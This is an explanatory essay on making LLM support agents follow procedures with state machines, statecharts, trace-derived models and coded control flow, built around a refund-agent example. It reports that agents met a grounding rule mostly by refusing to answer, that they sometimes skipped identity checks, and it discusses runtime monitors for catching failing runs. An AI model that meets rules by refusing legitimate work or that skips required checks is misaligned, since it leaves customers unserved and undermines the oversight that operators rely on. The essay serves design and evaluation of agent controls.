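Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, but correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Stopping the run lowered compliance for three models, because a stopped agent can't recover. In a real refund system, stopping halfway could also leave a payment unfinished.

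The score can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small Qwen model with a reward that gave half its weight to compliance and the rest to correct answers and similarity to the correct trace. On two types of procedure absent from training, the share of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803.

Agents can satisfy some rules by doing nothing. In another experiment, a rule required every name and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. A stricter prompt made the larger models keep this rule more often, but mostly because they refused to answer. Similarly, an agent that never pays anyone can't break a rule against paying too early, so the shop also needs rules about what must happen. Checking a rule also gives only a yes or no for each trace. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the safety of an agent with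 random behaviour is probabilistic, so the shop still has to repeat the runs and calculate a limit.

### Recovering a machine from traces

Many companies have thousands of traces but no written machine. Cho and colleagues build one from the traces in four steps:

1. Label each message with an activity, such as the name of the tool it calls.
2. Put the sequences of activities into a tree, so that traces share a branch for as long as they are identical.
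3. Merge all points in the tree that follow the same activity.
4. Delete any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Merging creates the loops. If an agent searches, edits and searches again, both searches become one state, and the machine can go from it to editing and back. The resulting machines, described earlier, have 7 to 43 states, and each took at most 110 milliseconds to build.

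The machine can predict an agent's next activity from how often each activity followed the current state. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini either these frequencies and common continuations or a summary of successful workflows. Its predictions were more accurate with the frequencies and continuations on all eight datasets, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, accuracy was 65.1 percent with them and 52.9 percent with the summary, though the researchers had also used this dataset to choose the format. When they gave the model the full list of states and transitions, accuracy was 52.2 percent. Counting which activity follows which gives almost the same frequencies, so the prediction doesn't depend on the states recording more than the latest activity.

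Cho and colleagues also used the machine to predict which runs would fail. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 for guessing. Whether a trace fitted the machine predicted failure no better than guessing. A classifier did much better, scoring 0.941 on telecom tasks and 0.799 on SWE-agent, a set of coding traces. It used how often a run visited each state, the errors and message lengths there, and how improbable the run's transitions were.

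The machine contributes less to these figures than it might appear. The same kind of classifier scored 0.813 with features based on states and 0.793 with ordinary features of the coding traces. A simple monitor that raised an alarm about a third of the way through a coding run had an F1 of 0.904, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914 because 84 percent of them failed. The features ranked unfinished runs with an AUROC of 0.66, which is better than guessing but weak grounds for stopping an agent.

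Merging points by their last activity treats a customer's message the same before and after authentication. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses the Alergia algorithm, which merges two points only if what happens afterwards is statistically similar. This is close to the Myhill–Nerode test, but uses observed futures instead of all possible ones. *ATLAS* applied Alergia to an agent that tries to break into vulnerable computers, using 20 runs per computer. On one computer, the agent found a setting that gave it full control but used it immediately only 30 percent of the time, a pattern that is hard to see in individual traces. On the retail tasks, Alergia produced 25 states and Cho and colleagues' method produced 19, but the extra states do not necessarily separate authenticated customers from the rest.

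A recovered machine describes what an agent has done, which may not be what it should have done. If the agent always skips the identity check, the machine won't include one. The fourth step can also delete rare violations, such as a refund that comes straight after an order lookup in one of 2,000 traces, although these are the transitions the shop most needs to see. For an audit, the shop should keep every transition and look at the rare ones first.

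A missing transition has not been observed, but the agent may still be able to make it. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 independent traces are enough to find all 51 transitions of the coding agent with 95 percent probability, if each appears in at least 1 percent of traces. Traces can't show how the agent would respond to an input that no customer has ever sent.

The shop can still compare the recovered machine with its own table. For the refund agent, it should label only the results of checks and final actions, because the last result then determines the state. A transition that appears only in the recovered machine is probably a violation, or a case that customers have reached but the table leaves blank. If a transition appears only in the table, the traces don't cover it, and the shop needs a script for it.

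## Where a finite state machine does not fit the task

A transition table fixes many of the faults of prose, because every case has its own cell. Other problems remain even if the table is complete and the agent follows it perfectly. They come from the formal model, which has one current state, takes one input at a time and remembers nothing else. The refund agent fits this model because its job is small. Other support work fits it less well, because parcels move during the conversation, customers change the subject, and several requests arrive at once.

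### Conditions that multiply

Suppose the agent also has to track the order and any refund. An order can be placed, shipped, delivered, returned or cancelled. The identity check can be not started, waiting for details, passed or failed, and a refund can be not due, due or paid. These conditions mostly change independently, so a flat machine needs a state for every combination, or 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. statecharts.dev's *State Machine* describes the combined states as the Cartesian product of all the variables' values. Each new condition multiplies the total, so a yes-or-no flag for gift orders would raise it to 120.

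The transitions multiply too. A parcel's arrival is one event, but the flat table needs an entry for it in each of the 12 combinations of identity and refund. Even with the eight original inputs, the table would have 480 cells and take roughly 2,800 tokens in Markdown. Some combinations make no sense, such as a paid refund after a failed identity check, but somebody has to review all 60 to find them.

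This is mainly a problem for the person who writes out the table. A program can often work from a few rules instead, as one did for the office projects in the September study.

### Variables and guards

Amounts and dates, like order numbers, are better kept outside the state, as variables. One DECIDE state is then enough for refunds of any size, because guards compare the values:

```text
DECIDE, on "reason given":
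  if days <= 30 and amount <= 200:  PAID; one refund call
  if days > 30 or amount > 200:     HUMAN; transfer
```

Variables also help when a customer's first message contains the order number, email, postcode and reason. The program described earlier looks up the order and then asks for the email that the customer has just given. A better program would store every detail it receives and skip any question already answered.

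The disadvantage is that the state's name no longer determines what happens next. Two customers in DECIDE with refunds of £20 and £500 get different outcomes from the same later inputs, so by the Myhill–Nerode test they are in different states. Testing the transition with one amount shows little about how other amounts are handled, so the shop has to add test cases on both sides of each limit, such as 30 and 31 days.

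### Nested states and parallel regions

The computer scientist David Harel began developing a richer notation while consulting for Israel Aircraft Industries. Harel (1987), in *Statecharts*, points out that two components with 1,000 states each make a million combined states. A statechart avoids listing them by splitting a state into parallel regions, each with its own current state. States can also contain other states, as in Chen and colleagues' SHERPA. Here is the larger refund agent as a statechart in text:

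```text
OPEN         on "asks for a person": HUMAN
  order:     placed -> shipped -> delivered -> returned
             placed -> cancelled
  identity:  not started -> waiting -> passed
             waiting -> failed
  refund:    not due -> due    on "within policy"
                               if order is delivered and identity is passed
             due -> paid       on "refund succeeded"
```

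The chart lists 12 small states instead of 60 combinations, and a parcel's arrival needs only one arrow. The regions don't have to be fully independent, because a guard in one can refer to the current state of another.

The guard on refunds also rules out most of the 60 combinations, because a refund can't become due until the order is delivered and the identity check has passed. But the agent can still reach 24 of them, and the ones nobody thought about can contain mistakes. Each region of this chart looks right on its own, but a customer who has already sent the kettle back can never get a refund, because the guard requires the order to be *delivered* and it is now *returned*.

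Harel's main example, a Citizen wristwatch, has similar surprises. According to the chart, pressing two particular buttons while setting the month will advance the month, sound the beeper and turn on the light all at once, and the real watch did this.

Nesting can make the machine nondeterministic. OPEN's transition to HUMAN applies to every state inside OPEN, so if one of those states has a different transition for the same input, the machine has two possible moves. Harel leaves it to the designer to avoid such contradictions.

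### Interruptions and several requests at once

Suppose the agent is in VERIFY and the customer asks whether the shop delivers to Norway. If answering questions is a separate state, a flat machine has no record of which state to return to afterwards. It would need three copies of the answering state, one each for returning to START, VERIFY and DECIDE.

While planning, Lei and colleagues' simulation agent asks the engineer for help only from its ANALYSIS state and always returns there, so one ordinary transition is enough. But its EXCEPTION state, which pauses the agent when the agent itself fails, can interrupt any state. To resume, the harness needs to have recorded which state was interrupted.

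Statecharts solve this with history, which lets a transition return to the most recently visited state in a group. A designer can also specify events that clear the history, such as removing the battery in Harel's chart of the watch. The shop might clear it after an hour of silence, so that whoever returns to the chat has to pass the identity check again.

A history state stores only one state at each level, so handling an interruption within another interruption requires a stack. The program pushes the current state onto the stack when an interruption begins and pops it when the interruption ends.

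| What the customer does | Current state | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|
| gives the order number for a kettle | VERIFY, kettle | empty |
| asks to change the address for a lamp | ADDRESS, lamp | VERIFY, kettle |
| asks about delivery to Norway | QUESTION | ADDRESS, lamp; VERIFY, kettle |
| reads the answer | ADDRESS, lamp | VERIFY, kettle |
| confirms the new address | VERIFY, kettle | empty |

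A machine with an unlimited stack is a pushdown automaton, which can do things no finite state machine can, such as check whether brackets match at any depth. Limiting the stack to three interruptions would make the machine finite again, and few customers would notice the limit.

A stack also works only if customers finish the latest topic first. They may return to the kettle before finishing with the lamp, or never return at all. For such customers, it is better to keep a list of open requests, each with its own state and data, as PolicyGuide does. Parallel regions can't replace this list, because the designer fixes their number in advance and a customer can open any number of requests. With a list, the program has to work out which request each message is about. Errors of this kind caused most of the problems when the September study reworded its requests.

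### What a sentence does better

The instruction "At any point, if the customer asks for a person, hand over" would take up to 60 arrows in the flat version of the larger agent. Harel starts from a similar sentence, which says that pulling a yellow handle ejects the pilot's seat in all airborne states. He designed nested states so that a diagram could express such a rule as briefly as a sentence does. Similarly, the instruction "answer general questions, then continue where you left off" can replace the stack, as long as the model keeps track of its place.

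Such sentences are short partly because they can be vague about when they apply. The watch's manual describes the light and the beeper test in the same way, although the test works only in some states. Harel had to do a lot of awkward button-pressing to find out which states those were.

*Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) compared a single prompt with coded states for an agent that helps people demonstrate tasks to a robot. In the coded version, one model call identified the action the person wanted, a program checked whether the current state allowed it, and a second call wrote the reply. The test covered six small models, two of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of eight configurations.

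When people gave vague replies or tried to trick the agent, coded states improved the choice of action in seven of the eight configurations. When people were unsure what to do next, coded states improved it in five and made it worse in three. That test had only 16 turns per configuration, so the drop from 94 to 81 percent for Qwen3 14B with reasoning amounts to two turns. Over all 166 turns, coded states raised accuracy from 61 to 93 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the single prompt, but only from 90 to 92 percent for Qwen3 14B with reasoning.

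### Tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance

Every remedy so far requires the designer to know the possible steps. In research and debugging, the designer often can't know them in advance, because each result determines what to try next. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's 2024 advice to use predefined workflows for known subtasks, and agents that choose their own next action when later steps depend on earlier findings.

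An intermediate option is a machine that can gain states during the task. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, April 2026) tested one on a puzzle from research on how children learn. The agent has five objects and a detector, and has to find out which objects activate the detector and whether any one of those is enough or all of them are needed together. In the main condition, the rule silently changes after a few activations, from requiring A and B together to requiring C, D and E together. The instructions don't mention that the rule can change.

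All three versions of the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first had only the instructions. The second also had a graph of four states, for testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. The model proposed the next state, and a program checked whether the graph allowed the move.

The third version added four monitors to the graph. The one for rule changes worked as follows:

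1. After at least ten steps, a smaller model rated from 0 to 10 how clearly a rule that used to work had stopped working.
2. If the rating was 6 or higher, the program added a state for investigating a changed rule and connected it to the existing states.
3. The program sent the agent a message that the rule appeared to have changed and that the new state was available.

Each version had 50 runs with the hard rule. Agents that answered before the change were always right, and those that answered after it without reactivating the detector were always wrong.

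| Version | Answered before the change | No activation after the change | Activated it again, right | Activated it again, wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 | 70% |
| Four-state graph | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 | 68% |
| Graph and monitors | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 90% |

Alderete and colleagues credit the graph with 94 percent of the gain in accuracy, but they count only runs in which the agent activated the detector again. In those runs, accuracy rose from 73 percent with the instructions alone to 94 percent with the graph and 95 percent with the monitors. Across all runs, the graph alone did not change accuracy. It led agents to test more thoroughly, so more of them reached the change, but many of those agents then gave the old answer. The monitors largely prevented that error.

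It's hard to tell whether the new state helped, because the agent also received a message that the rule had probably changed, which was much of what it had to discover. No version was tested with the message but without the new state, or with all the states from the start. When the second rule was easier, the bare model also did nearly as well as the model with the graph and monitors. Over 110 such runs, it got 87 percent right, compared with 89 percent with the graph and monitors and 77 percent with the graph alone.

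The monitors didn't help with every surprise. When the right objects activated the detector only 70 percent of the time, all three versions scored between 73 and 77 percent. The relevant monitor detected the randomness in 77 percent of those runs, but the state it added didn't help the agent handle it.

The designers had also written all four extra states in advance. In effect, the agent had an eight-state machine with half its states hidden until a monitor revealed them. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can switch to a prepared procedure at the right moment, but not whether it can invent one.

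Some current systems let the model write its own procedure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a JavaScript program for the task and a separate runtime executes it. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* explains that planning and carrying out the work in the same context window works well for many coding tasks but can break down on long ones. The program can resume after an interruption. The code fixes the order of steps, but if the model leaves out a necessary check when writing the program, every run will skip it.

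### Whether control flow belongs in code

In *Agents Need Control Flow, Not More Prompts*, Suh (2026) argues that reliable agents need control flow, the logic that determines which step comes next, in software. Suh says that anyone who has resorted to "MANDATORY or DO NOT SKIP" has reached the limit of prompting, and compares a prompt to a programming language whose statements are only suggestions. Programmers can build large systems because each part behaves predictably enough to understand on its own, which is not true of the prompts in a chain.

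Suh wants explicit transitions and checkpoints, with the LLM as one component. He adds that a fixed order isn't enough, because an agent can also fail silently. Without checks in code, a company has to watch the agent, audit every result or trust it.

The essay contains no measurements. The experiments with gates support its main point for actions that must never happen, but prompting may achieve more than Suh suggests. In the September study, one plain sentence in the brief stopped DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning enabled, from repeating finished steps.

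Anthropic makes the strongest case against using a finite state machine in its April 2026 article on harnesses. It argues that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date and can then hold the model back. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early when its context was running out, so Anthropic's engineers added code to the harness to clear the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the added code had become "dead weight".

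Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores in a sample of internal coding tests by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut costs by 33 to 67 percent.

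These results are good evidence that strong models need less instruction for coding. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent will follow a required order of steps. For example, Anthropic replaced a rule that Claude should write almost no comments in code with an instruction to match the surrounding code. How much to comment is a matter of taste, which a capable model can judge from context. By contrast, the shop requires an identity check because it doesn't want the agent to judge whether a customer seems honest. An evaluation that scores only the finished code also wouldn't reveal a skipped step.

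OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* applies the idea to customer service. Its sample prompt instructs the agent to resolve the customer's issue from start to finish and lists criteria for success, such as basing the decision on the policy and account data. None of them requires an identity check before a payment. The guide reserves words like "never" for actions that should never happen, so the shop could add the rule there, but it would work only if the model followed it.

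Both companies make an exception for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic suggests giving such actions their own tools, so that the harness can require the user's confirmation. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 provides a prompt paragraph telling the agent to keep working but to check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions. Unlike Anthropic's approach, this depends on the agent following its instructions.

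Will Larson describes a middle way in *Building an internal agent*. He wanted an agent to mark messages in a company chat channel once the code changes they linked to had been merged. A four-step prompt worked well, except that the agent sometimes marked changes that were still waiting for review, so nobody looked at them. His team added a setting that lets an ordinary Python program run the workflow instead. The program has the same tools and can call a model for the parts that need judgement.

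The team still starts every workflow with the model and rewrites it in code only if the model proves too slow or unreliable. Claude Code can nearly always do the rewrite in one attempt. Better models therefore make coded workflows easier to build and make some of them unnecessary.

Larson gives no error rates, and the method depends on somebody noticing the mistakes. A wrong mark in a chat channel is easy to spot and does little harm. A shop that introduced refunds this way might learn that its identity check was unreliable only after paying the wrong people, so that check should be in code from the start.
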